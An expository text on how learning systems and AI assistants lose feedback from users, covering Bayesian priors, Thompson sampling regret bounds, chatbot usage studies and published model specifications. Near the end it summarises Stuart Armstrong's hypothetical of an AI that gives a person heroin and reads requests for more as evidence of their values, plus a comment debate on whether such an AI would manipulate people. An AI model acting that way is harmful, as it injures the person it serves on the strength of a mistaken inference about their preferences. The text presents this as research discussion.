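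The man who had switched off the automatic Away feature took part again. He now said that the thermostat didn't need him to "babysit" it. His records showed that it had been cooling his empty house at weekends, because he had never changed the Away temperature from its original 80°F, though he normally let the house reach 85°F when he was out. He had noticed and reacted to a mistake in his first weeks because it made him uncomfortable, but this later one only wasted energy, and he learned of it because a researcher asked.

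Owners in this study also gave feedback selectively. They still adjusted the temperature when they were too hot or too cold, so the thermostat kept getting feedback about discomfort, but it got almost none about wasted energy. Such a system can appear to have satisfied users and a steady flow of corrections while getting no corrections about one of its two goals.

Operators can misread this kind of silence as failure. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and learned from users' rewards and punishments when to introduce topics, start word games or say nothing. From May to October 2000 it made 63,123 choices and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 choices. A handful of dedicated users did much more of the training than the rest.

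The program had learned suitable behaviour for the users who expressed clear preferences, even though the average reward fell over those five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to changing tastes, as people grew used to the program or bored with it, and to a tendency for satisfied users to stop giving any feedback. An operator who assumed the falling average meant the program was getting worse might have changed behaviour that those users liked.

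### Why a settled system gets less feedback

Other researchers had also seen trainers give less feedback as an agent learned. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) points out that the trainers could be tired, or they could be judging each action against the agent's usual behaviour. A trainer who judges this way praises an improvement, then stops once it has become normal.

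They tested part of this second explanation with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. Each worker learned beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly in its first two runs. In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden area but wasn't the shortest. The workers scored each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The average score for the first step of the third run depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. It was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

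MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity called the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does. The office assistant shows what this implies. Suppose that drafting is worth 0.7 and waiting 0.5:

| How often the assistant drafts | Average value of its behaviour | Feedback on a draft | Feedback on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
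| Half the time | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Always | 0.7 | 0 | none, since it never waits |
| Never | 0.5 | none, since it never drafts | 0 |

A user who gives feedback in this way stops once the assistant settles into a routine, whether that routine is the better or the worse one, so the user's silence gives no information about which one it is.

The dog experiment suggests that people score more harshly than the formula predicts. A dog that had been alright before did nothing new in its third run, so the formula predicts a score near 0, but the workers gave it the lowest average of all. However, they knew that a better route existed, while a user who has never seen the assistant write a good draft has no such comparison to make. The workers also had to score every step, while users don't have to comment. The experiment therefore shows how people change the sign of their feedback, but not how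 often they would have stayed silent.

This result matters when choosing a learning algorithm. Some algorithms predict the score a trainer will give each action and pick the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer praises a good action less because it has become normal, its predicted score can fall until the agent unlearns it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an example of this with a robot. Their own algorithm treats feedback as a comment on the agent's current behaviour and makes no change when no feedback arrives, so the agent keeps both its good and bad habits when the trainer is silent.

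Engineers have also started to test what happens when people stop giving feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a person will stop before the agent has finished learning, and reports that earlier algorithms learn worse once this happens. Most of its results come from simulated people, who stop at a time the researchers choose in advance, regardless of how the agent performs. These simulations can therefore measure how much learning suffers when feedback stops, but not whether an agent's mistakes cause people to stop.

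### Habits among chatbot users

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot conversations by 7,955 users, far more people than in any of the thermostat or training studies. The users had agreed to share their conversations through a public website that offered access to OpenAI's models. The researchers separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". The curves they fitted for regular users imply that after 20 conversations a typical person had brought about 14 kinds of task but used only three or four kinds of wording. Most of the variety in wording appeared within the first three to five conversations.

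People who varied their wording more at the start stayed longer. The researchers measured variety as the average distance between a user's early messages, where 0 means identical wording. Each additional 0.01 was associated with about 5 to 6% more days of use. The paper sometimes describes this as an effect of early exploration, but also states that the data can't support causal claims. Someone who lost interest after a poor answer would show little variety and leave early, but so would someone who got what they needed on the first attempt.

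Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found similar persistence among 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Individuals changed little, and most of the change in the user population came from newcomers with different habits. The clearest trend within individuals was a drop of roughly 10 to 30% in the number of different purposes and subjects between the first and last quarter of their active days, which Hicke and Tomlinson call a shift from exploration to exploitation. But in a larger release of the data that Zhu and colleagues used, they found that less active users broadened their use over time, although that data set identifies people only by internet address and may confuse one person with another.

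A narrower range of requests reduces what a system can learn about its users, even if they keep talking to it every day. But neither study tests whether mistakes cause the narrowing. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model judge whether the chatbot had completed each task, and the most active users had higher completion rates from early on. Early failures may have driven less active users away, or people with well-defined tasks may both succeed more and return more. The completion measure is also weak. Two human judges agreed with each other on only 62% of a test sample, and Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion mainly as a sign of how concrete the request was.

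Both studies also leave out the people most likely to have left because of a mistake, such as a user who got one bad answer and never came back. Zhu and colleagues exclude anyone with three or fewer conversations, and Hicke and Tomlinson exclude people active on fewer than four days when they compare early with late behaviour. These exclusions are sensible because a study of habits needs people who stayed long enough to form them.

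Zhu and colleagues propose that users can stop experimenting even when the assistant makes no mistakes. A chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any message, so a user whose first wording works tolerably well has little reason to try another. This user is like the greedy learner that settled on the 0.7 option. If the assistant also repeats only what has gone well, the two can stay in a mediocre routine even though neither is at fault.

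Such habits can loosen when the model changes. The website added GPT-4, a more capable model, about six months after opening, and 246 people in the data used both the old model and the new one for more than three conversations each. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last ones to the old model about as much as a newcomer's early messages differ from one another. These people chose to switch and may have been unusually curious, so the comparison doesn't prove that an announced change would make everyone explore again. Without such a change, users offer much of the variety they ever will in their first few conversations, when an assistant still relies largely on its initial assumptions.

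## Declaring a prior before the first user arrives

The assistant has almost no evidence about a new user, so its starting belief largely determines how it reacts to a bad draft. With a good starting belief, the assistant may still write a bad draft, but it will keep drafting afterwards, so the user's reactions can correct that belief.

### What a few imaginary successes buy

Starting from the flat prior, Beta(1,1), the office assistant had a probability of 3/7, or 43%, of wrongly giving up on a user who welcomes 70% of drafts. Suppose its designers add *k* imaginary successes, which makes the prior Beta(1 + *k*, 1). After *s* welcome and *f* unwelcome drafts, the estimate is

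(1 + *k* + *s*) / (2 + *k* + *s* + *f*),

which is at least 0.5 exactly when *f* is no more than *s* + *k*. The assistant now stops only when unwelcome drafts outnumber welcome ones by *k* + 1. Its lead has to fall *k* + 1 steps, each with probability 3/7, so the chance of stopping for good is (3/7)^(*k* + 1).

The table shows losses, measured in welcome drafts. The third and fourth columns are for the user who welcomes 70% of drafts, and the last column is for a user who welcomes fewer than half and would be better off without drafts.

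| Prior | Starting estimate | Chance of stopping for good | Average loss per 1,000 messages | Total loss with a user better off without drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One imaginary failure added, Beta(1,2) | 0.33 | Never starts | 200 | 0 |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 43% | 86 | 0.5 |
| *k* = 1, Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 18% | 37 | 1 |
| *k* = 2, Beta(3,1) | 0.75 | 8% | 16 | 1.5 |
| *k* = 3, Beta(4,1) | 0.80 | 3% | 7 | 2 |
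| *k* = 5, Beta(6,1) | 0.86 | 0.6% | 1 | 3 |

Adding a single imaginary failure to the prior has the opposite effect. The assistant starts with an estimate of one third, which is too low for it to draft anything. A few good drafts would outweigh this weak prior, but the assistant never sends any, so a designer who meant to be slightly cautious has switched the feature off.

The last column follows from a short calculation. If the user welcomes a share *p* of drafts, with *p* below one half, each draft loses 0.5 − *p* compared with waiting. The assistant's lead falls by 1 − 2*p* per draft on average, so it sends an average of (*k* + 1) / (1 − 2*p*) drafts before it stops. Multiplying the loss per draft by the number of drafts gives an average total loss of (*k* + 1) / 2, whatever the value of *p*. Each imaginary success therefore adds a one-time loss of half a welcome draft for each user who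 doesn't want drafts.

Going from the flat prior to *k* = 3 gives the 70% user about 79 more welcome drafts per thousand messages, and gives a user who doesn't want drafts 1.5 more unwanted ones. The change is worthwhile even if there are fifty users who don't want drafts for every 70% user. This assumes that an unwanted draft never drives anyone away. If it does, the change is harder to justify.

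The priors Beta(4,1), Beta(8,2) and Beta(80,20) all have a mean of 0.8, but each takes more evidence to shift than the one before. For a user who welcomes 70% of drafts, the system has a 3% chance of stopping for good with Beta(4,1) and a 0.3% chance with Beta(8,2). With Beta(80,20) it almost never stops, but it also sends about 150 drafts to a user who welcomes only 30% of them before it stops.

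Designers may add imaginary successes because they believe most users like drafts, or only to keep the assistant trying them, as Zhou and colleagues did with their adjusted greedy learners. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so designers should state their reason when they declare the prior. If most users turn out to dislike drafts, the belief was wrong, but it may still have been sound to keep the assistant trying them.

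### How much a good prior can save

These figures are for a greedy learner, but Thompson sampling also gains from a good prior. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied a learner with a list of complete theories about the rewards, one of which is true. They prove that with two options, two theories and a prior weight *p* close to 1 on the true theory, regret over *T* rounds is at most of order √((1 − *p*)*T*). They also construct problems on which regret is that large.

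With *p* = 0.99 and *T* = 10,000, the formula gives √(0.01 × 10,000) = 10. The formula leaves out a constant, but the regret on Liu and Li's hard problem is easy to bound directly. Option A succeeds 50% of the time under both theories. Option B succeeds about 46.5% of the time under the true theory and 53.5% under the false one. The learner picks B with a probability equal to its current weight on the false theory, which starts at 1%. On average this weight never rises above its starting value, so the learner tries B at most about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. Each try loses an average of 0.035 of a success, so the total regret is at most 3.5. Liu and Li's lower bound for the same problem is about 0.7.

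If the theories differed more about B, each wrong try would add more regret, but the learner would also rule out the false theory sooner. This is why regret grows with the square root of *T* rather than in proportion to it. Reducing the doubt from 4% to 1% halves the bound on regret.

The proof requires *p* to be above 7/8, and even higher where one result can shift the learner's beliefs a lot. No designer can check this in advance, because *p* is the weight on whichever theory turns out to be true. Someone who puts 99% on the false theory has a *p* of 0.01, so the result for good priors does not apply.

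### Taking the prior from earlier users

The most direct source for a numerical prior is the record of earlier users. If their welcome rates have mean *m* and variance *v*, the matching Beta distribution has

α + β = *m*(1 − *m*) / *v* − 1, with α = *m*(α + β).

Suppose earlier users welcomed 70% of drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between users. Then α + β is 0.21/0.04 − 1 = 4.25, and the prior is roughly Beta(3, 1.3). With this prior, a new assistant has an 18% chance of wrongly giving up on a user who welcomes 70% of drafts, the same as with one imaginary success. If the standard deviation had been 0.1, the prior would be Beta(14, 6) and the chance would be about 0.05%, because earlier users predict the next one better when they are more alike.

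A prior based on earlier assistants' records can be too low if those assistants were themselves starved. Suppose every earlier user welcomed 70% of drafts, and all their assistants started from the flat prior. Then 30% of the assistants stopped after one unwelcome draft, with a recorded welcome rate of zero. Another 13% stopped somewhat later, with rates below one half. The remaining 57% have long records with rates close to 70%. The average of these rates is about 45%, and a new assistant that starts from that estimate never drafts.

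Designers can avoid this by using data from a trial in which the assistant kept drafting regardless of the reactions. They can also fit the prior to the individual reactions by maximum likelihood, which treats a record of one draft as weak evidence.

### Declaring how the options are related

A designer who can't estimate the value of any option may still know how the options are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* notes that a greedy learner succeeds if it knows the sum of two options' values.

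Suppose that for every message either drafting or waiting is right, but never both. The values of the two actions then sum to 1, so if a user would welcome 70% of drafts, waiting is right 30% of the time. Suppose also that the assistant can tell whether waiting was right by checking whether the user then wrote a reply. Every message now provides evidence about drafting, even when the assistant waits. A bad first draft still makes the assistant wait, but with each message drafting's lead over waiting rises by one with probability 0.7 or falls by one with probability 0.3. The lead returns to zero after 2.5 messages on average, and the assistant drafts again. However long it runs, the assistant can expect to wait wrongly on fewer than two messages in total.

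The assistant doesn't need to know the exact total. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo prove a version of their result for infinite lists of theories. It assumes that knowing an inferior option's approximate value is enough to show that the option is inferior. In the example, waiting is worth 0.3, so the assistant only needs to know that the total is comfortably above 0.6. With a user who welcomes 55% of drafts, waiting is worth 0.45, and the assistant must know that the total is above 0.9.

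This approach assumes that people who write their own replies would have wanted a draft. But some write their own because they enjoy it or because the message is delicate. An assistant that counts each of those replies as a missed opportunity will draft too much.

A declared relation can also sound informative and still leave a decoy. Suppose the assistant is told that a draft's value is the sum of one number for length and one for tone. In truth, a short draft gains 0.5 and a long one loses 0.5, while a formal draft gains 0.1 and an informal one loses 0.1. Short formal drafts are then worth 0.6 and short informal ones 0.4. A false theory in which shortness adds 0.3 and informality adds 0.1 also values short informal drafts at 0.4, but it ranks them first, so an assistant that writes only short informal drafts never sees evidence against it.

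Slivkins, Xu and Zuo build their decoys for additive problems the same way, by reversing the sign of the weakest feature and adjusting the size of the others. A designer can check a proposed structure by looking for such a decoy for each inferior option.

### Asking the user, or simulating one

A new user can also say what they want. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* gives examples such as "Always ask before purchases over $50". A stated preference describes this user rather than the average one, and a single sentence can tell the system what it would otherwise take many drafts to discover. But stating preferences takes effort, and users may not know how they will feel about a feature they have never tried.

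Designers can measure how much weight an answer deserves by comparing what earlier users said with how they later reacted. If users who said yes to drafts welcomed 80% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across users, the formula above gives α + β = 3. A "yes" then counts as three imaginary drafts, which is enough to start drafting but lets the user's actual reactions have most of the influence.

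If there are no users yet, designers can ask a language model what people would want. In the 1,000-persona study, researchers took personas from a dataset based on US census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, an assistant proposed an action, and the simulated person judged it and explained why. The researchers used the resulting examples, about 100,000 in all, to train a model small enough to run on a phone. After training, its decisions about when to step in matched the simulated users' wishes 82% of the time, up from 14%.

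These scores depend heavily on the simulator. In a later comparison, agreement on timing was 88% when GPT-4.1 played the users, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. Raising the number of training personas from 10 to 100 helped, but going to 1,000 didn't help further, possibly because the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. A designer who set the strength of a prior by counting simulated examples would therefore be far too confident in it.

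The researchers also tested the assistant on 34 people, who read short illustrated scenes and chose between its response and one from an unpersonalised baseline. They preferred the trained assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. The assistant had learned from simulated people and knew nothing about the participants, so this tests its starting defaults more than its ability to adapt to individuals. The researchers treat the figure as descriptive, because each person made ten choices and, with a sample of this size, they could reliably detect only a preference rate of about 74% or higher.

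In a second part of the study, the same people went through ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to them, one that didn't, or one that alternated between the two. On average, people rated the adaptive version higher for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Nobody used the assistant in daily life, so the study doesn't show whether a simulated prior keeps people giving feedback.

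In this design, the assistant stores each user's adjustments separately from its trained defaults, and an adjustment fades when no recent feedback supports it. This could help against starvation, because an assistant that has become quiet after some bad reactions gradually returns to its defaults and may try again. But it can also forget a correct lesson when a satisfied user stops giving feedback.

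### Written principles

Companies that build general-purpose assistants describe much of the assistants' starting point in prose. Anthropic's constitution sets out principles that guide how its models behave. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. With a new user, instructions leave most situations uncovered, and prose can guide a model in these cases even when nobody has any counts for them.

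The defaults in such a document are the parts closest to a prior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and acknowledges that the defaults won't suit everyone. A later revision adds guidance on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A default resembles a prior when it comes with an instruction to revise it in light of evidence.

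Comparing a default of this kind to a prior is still an analogy, because a prior has a stated strength, while no one has specified how many annoyed reactions should outweigh the default. An explicit instruction can also overturn a default at once, whereas a prior changes gradually. The firm safety boundaries in these documents aren't beliefs about users, and no amount of user feedback is supposed to change them.

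There is one place in the training of language models where the term is mathematically exact. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/λ).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. Suppose the starting model asks first 20% of the time and otherwise acts without asking, and the reward model scores asking 1 point higher. With λ = 1, the trained model asks first about 40% of the time; with λ = 0.5, about 65%. A larger λ therefore means a stronger prior. But this prior is a distribution over the model's answers, and the written principles affect it only to the extent that training has instilled them in the model.

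*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems* proposes translating principles into numbers more literally. For example, an action that restricts someone's autonomy would start with a 0.1 probability of being allowed. A diagnostic system would start out expecting 80% of cases to be serious, because missing a serious illness is worse than raising a false alarm.

The 80% in the second example reflects how harmful it is to miss a serious illness, not how many patients have one, so the system would begin by overestimating the danger. As real cases accumulated, they would outweigh the prior and remove the caution it was meant to provide. It is better to estimate the probability of illness without inflating it, and to act at a lower probability when a miss would be very harmful. In the office example, the designers should likewise declare separately how often they expect users to welcome a draft and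 how much harm they think an unwelcome one does.

### What declaring adds

The objection that a prior learned from data is just ordinary pretraining is largely right for the 1,000-persona study. Its first stage is supervised training on simulated data, and its second is adaptation to feedback. Calling the first stage a prior wouldn't change what the model learns, and the term adds nothing if the same data could train the assistant directly.

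A prior is declared if its designers can state in advance how feedback will change the system's behaviour. With Beta(4,1), anyone can work out that the assistant stops when unwelcome drafts outnumber welcome ones by four, and that it will wrongly stop for about 3% of users who welcome 70% of drafts. A fine-tuned model also stops after some number of bad reactions, but its developers have to find that number by experiment. Designers who declare a prior can also state how the system interprets silence. A learned prior counts as declared once its developers have measured and published its stopping point, its error rate and how it interprets silence.

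Declaring a prior lets other people inspect and criticize it in ways they couldn't if it existed only in a model's weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives public inspection as a reason for publishing the Model Spec, saying that people should be able to understand and help shape AI. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one. He judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in hard cases.

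Declaring a prior also makes correction easier, because people can compare the declaration with the system's behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Such tests are necessary because a model may not behave as its published principles describe. When the revised Spec came out, OpenAI said that its models didn't yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. The check is simpler for the office assistant. If its designers declared a welcome rate of 80% but measure 50% in a trial, they know which number to change.

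A declaration can also prepare users for mistakes. A user who welcomes 70% of drafts still has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the first three unwelcome. Users who know this may be less likely to conclude from one bad draft that the assistant is useless.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested this idea with an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the calendar. People expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%. They built two versions. On the same 20 emails, one raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests.

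Before using the assistant, some participants saw a gauge showing its accuracy, some saw examples of how it made decisions, and some could move a slider between more and fewer detections. In a first experiment with 150 recruits, the gauge lowered the accuracy people expected by about 11 percentage points, though they still expected more than 50%. The gauge also slightly reduced their sense of control, while the slider increased it.

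In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people and kept 325 after attention checks. Preparing users made them more willing to accept the version of the assistant that missed most requests, which users found more disappointing. On a seven-point scale, unprepared users rated their acceptance of this version at 4.56 after using it, compared with 5.23 for those who had seen one of the three aids. Preparation had no significant effect on acceptance of the other version, or of both versions taken together. These results fit the theory that people react to the difference between what they expected and what they got, but the groups were small, with only 23 unprepared users of the disappointing version.

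The slider had the clearest effect of the three. Among users of that version, average acceptance fell by 0.17 points with the slider and by 0.81 without preparation. The researchers had fixed each version's detections in advance, so the slider seems to have made people more tolerant of the errors without reducing them. In a system that learns, designers could connect such a slider to the prior to give users real control and record a stated preference.

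Kocielnik and colleagues had expected users to prefer the version with few false alarms, as designers commonly believe. Users instead preferred the one that missed fewer requests, probably because ignoring a wrong highlight is less work than scheduling a meeting the system missed. When an unwanted suggestion is this easy to ignore, a designer has more reason to add imaginary successes to the prior.

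The researchers paid these participants to use the assistant for a single session of about ten minutes, and measured what they said about it. The study therefore supports the idea that preparation softens people's attitude to early errors, but it doesn't show whether prepared users keep rating and correcting a system after those errors.

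## When the declared prior is wrong

The imaginary successes that keep the office assistant drafting for a user who likes most drafts also keep it drafting for a user who doesn't. Suppose a user welcomes only 30% of drafts. With the flat prior, the assistant sends this user 2.5 drafts on average before it stops. With three imaginary successes (*k* = 3) it sends 10, which is a small burden if the user reacts to every draft.

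Few users rate every draft. Suppose this one rates a random 2% of drafts and the assistant learns nothing from the rest. With *k* = 3 it still needs 10 ratings on average, so it sends about 500 drafts, about 350 of them unwelcome. With the flat prior it would send 125. A real user would probably switch the feature off or leave long before the 500th draft. The prior, which was meant to prevent feedback starvation, would then have cut off the feedback that could have corrected it.

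Scarce ratings also weaken the case for a hopeful prior. When users reacted to every draft, *k* = 3 was worthwhile even if those who didn't want drafts outnumbered those who did by fifty to one. If users rate only 2% of drafts, moving from the flat prior to *k* = 3 gives a user who welcomes 70% of drafts about 72 more welcome ones over the first thousand messages, but leaves a user who welcomes 30% worse off by the equivalent of about 68 welcome drafts. The change is then worthwhile only if users who want drafts are about as common as users who don't, even before counting anyone who leaves.

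An overly pessimistic prior is harder to detect than an overly optimistic one. If the prior is too optimistic, the assistant writes drafts that users don't want, and their ratings slowly reveal the error. But an assistant that starts with one imaginary failure never drafts, so it gets no ratings at all.

Designers can guard against this by requiring a trial. Suppose the assistant must send ten drafts and ask the user to rate each one, whatever its current estimate. If the user welcomes 70% of drafts, an assistant with the pessimistic prior has about an 80% chance of drafting permanently, compared with none without the trial. If the user welcomes 30%, the trial leaves them worse off by about the value of two welcome drafts.

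### How much a wrong prior can cost

Thompson sampling is less fragile than a greedy rule, but it also performs worse with a bad prior. Liu and Li prove that if the prior gives the true theory a small weight *p*, regret over *T* rounds is at most of order √(*T*/*p*). They also construct problems where regret reaches this order.

In one such problem, option A succeeds 53.5% of the time under the true theory and 46.5% under the false one, while option B succeeds 50% of the time under both. The prior gives the true theory a weight of 1%, and there are 10,000 rounds. Only A's results distinguish the theories, and at first the learner tries A about once in a hundred rounds. It needs about 460 tries of A, on average, to give the two theories equal weight, but at its starting rate it would make only 100. Lucky results speed some learners up, but the average loss is still roughly 300 successes out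 of a possible 354. In the earlier example, where the true theory had a weight of 99%, the average loss was at most 3.5.

The proof uses the inverse of the truth's weight, 1/*p*, which stays constant on average as results arrive, however the learner chooses its options. A weight of 1% therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.1%. This means that bad luck rarely discredits the true theory, and the learner loses because it collects so little evidence in the theory's favour.

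*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies short runs, such as a news site's first few recommendations to a new reader, who may leave before the data outweigh a bad prior. The paper measures the prior's error by ε, the largest gap between the prior's probability for any event and the true probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong prior lowers Thompson sampling's expected total reward over *H* rounds by at most 2*H*²ε. In each round, the error changes the learner's choice with probability at most 2ε. The chance that it changes any choice over *H* rounds is therefore at most 2*H*ε, and a changed run can lose at most *H*.

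With ε = 0.01, the limit is 2 out of a possible 10 after 10 rounds. After 50 rounds it is 50, the whole reward, so it is no longer informative. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the squared horizon is unavoidable in the worst case, when there are many more options than rounds. Their guarantee is therefore useful mainly for small errors, whereas the flat prior and Beta(4,1) differ by an ε of about 0.47.

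*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the average loss per round doesn't shrink as runs get longer. A safe option succeeds half the time. A risky option is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%, but the declared prior gives the 75% rate a probability of only 1/*T*², where *T* is the number of rounds. Thompson sampling tries the risky option only when it draws the 75% rate. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the chance of that is one in a million each round and less than one in a thousand over the whole run. It therefore loses about 0.125 of a success per round on average. A longer run has about the same average loss because its prior gives the 75% rate an even lower probability.

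Cai and colleagues call this error minimal because a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions grows only with the logarithm of *T*. By ordinary standards the error is large, since the prior assigns a one-in-a-million probability to something that is true half the time.

Cai and colleagues explain why these results are compatible with the standard guarantees for Thompson sampling, under which the loss per round tends to zero. Those guarantees keep the problem and the prior fixed as the run grows. The worst-case results use a new problem for each run length, and the prior's weight on the truth can shrink as the run gets longer. If the weight stayed at one in a million, the learner would eventually try the risky option. Each success would triple the odds that the option is good and each failure would cut them to a third, so the learner would settle on a good option in the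 end. But an assistant that handles 20 messages a day would take 137 years to reach a million messages.

### A prior that the learner never tests

A learner can also be stuck with a bad prior even if it plans ahead and gives every possibility some weight. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent, gives a weight above zero to every environment that a computer program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some priors can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however poor.

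A prior can keep an agent on a particular policy by giving most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent complies, this world and the ordinary one produce the same observations, so no evidence shifts weight between them. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing world has 91% of the weight. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from following it.

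Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. For the office assistant, the equivalent is a belief that one unrequested draft will make the user abandon the assistant for good. Waiting never tests that belief, and even an assistant that fully understands the value of information would wait, because it expects the test to drive the user away.

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration to the agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to do this. Thompson sampling helps because the agent sometimes acts as if there were no punishment. If the punishment is real, however, exploring triggers it. A designer who suspects that bad drafts drive users away should therefore estimate how often this happens from other evidence, such as a small trial, before building that estimate into the prior.

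### Wrong assumptions about what feedback means

The assistant also needs an account of how ratings relate to what the user wants. If that account is wrong, collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose again that users rate a random 2% of drafts. If the user welcomes 30% of drafts, an assistant that counts silence as approval will record 98.6% as welcome and will almost never stop. If the user welcomes 70%, an assistant that counts silence as rejection will record only 1.4% as welcome and, with *k* = 3, will stop after about four drafts.

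Selective response causes a subtler error. Suppose the 70% user rates 6% of unwelcome drafts but only 2% of welcome ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the assistant gets 18 bad ratings and 14 good ones. If it treats these as a fair sample, it is certain to stop eventually, however many imaginary successes it started with. A stronger prior only delays this, from about 1,000 drafts on average with *k* = 3 to about 25,000 with *k* = 100.

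More ratings of the same kind can't reveal the problem either. A user who welcomes 44% of drafts and rates 3.2% of them at random produces the same mix of good ratings, bad ratings and silence, even though the assistant should draft for one user and wait for the other. To tell them apart, designers need something besides voluntary ratings, such as asking about a random sample of drafts and getting an answer nearly every time.

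In the online essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI will learn the wrong values under almost any prior if it relies on a false assumption about how behaviour reflects preferences. Nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour without an assumption that connects the two, which he calls a bridging law. A common choice is to assume that people know what they value and act on it rationally, apart from random errors. Armstrong objects that people's knowledge of their own values is imperfect and that their errors are biased rather than random. His extreme example is an AI that gives a person heroin and takes the request for more as proof that the person values it. He concludes that designers need a joint prior over what people may value and how those values may show in their behaviour.

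In the comments, a critic argued that such an AI would have no reason to rig the evidence by manipulating people, because an agent that reasons consistently about one fixed but unknown set of values can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a direction it chooses. Armstrong replied that the AI wouldn't regard giving heroin as rigging, since under its bridging law the person's response is legitimate evidence. But the critic accepted that an AI with a false assumption could give someone heroin as an honest test and misread the result. The case against relying on the prior alone therefore doesn't depend on whether the AI would manipulate people on purpose.

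### How strong to make the prior

Designers have better evidence about the strength of a prior than about any other safeguard. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a router that sends each request to one of three language models and learns from the quality of the answers. In one experiment, its developers gave the router priors worth 10, 100 or 1,000 imaginary observations and ran each version 20 times on 1,824 requests. Some priors came from representative requests, and others from the same data with the scores of the best and worst models swapped. Without a prior, the median regret was 78.2.

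| Source of the prior | Strength 10 | Strength 100 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative requests | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

The weak prior improved results when it was right and did not worsen the median result when it was wrong. The strongest prior helped more when it was right but raised regret by 37% when it was wrong. If these right and wrong cases were the only two possibilities, a designer would need to be about 75% sure of the prior to prefer a strength of 1,000 to 10. Partial errors did less harm. At every strength, a prior based only on maths questions, on which the three models hardly differ, still beat having no prior.

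*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a language-model agent on a file-reading task. Performance fell gradually as the prior got worse, and the largest drop came from a prior that was confident and wrong. Neither experiment involved people who might stop responding. In the router experiment, another language model graded the answers, so every choice produced a score. If users rate only 2% of drafts, it takes about 500 drafts to collect enough ratings to match a prior worth 10 observations, compared with 10 drafts if they rate everything. Designers should therefore set the prior's strength based on the number of ratings they expect, not the number of drafts.

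The router also discounts old evidence by 0.3% per request, so an observation loses half its weight after about 230 requests. When its developers tuned it to cope with the sudden failure of one model, this discount reduced performance in stable conditions by only about 0.08%. Forgetting can restart a starved assistant only by returning it to its prior, so it won't help if that prior was too pessimistic to allow a first draft.

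### Keeping doubt, and checking the prior

Liu and Li's bounds also show why designers should leave some weight on every theory they consider possible. Suppose a designer is choosing whether to put a weight of 99.99% or 95% on the favoured of two theories, with 10,000 rounds ahead. If the favoured theory is right, choosing 95% raises the bound on loss from about 1 to about 22, ignoring constants. If it is wrong, choosing 95% lowers the bound from 10,000, the most the learner could lose, to about 450. This is a theoretical argument about worst cases, and it assumes a learner that sometimes acts on the less favoured theory, as Thompson sampling does.

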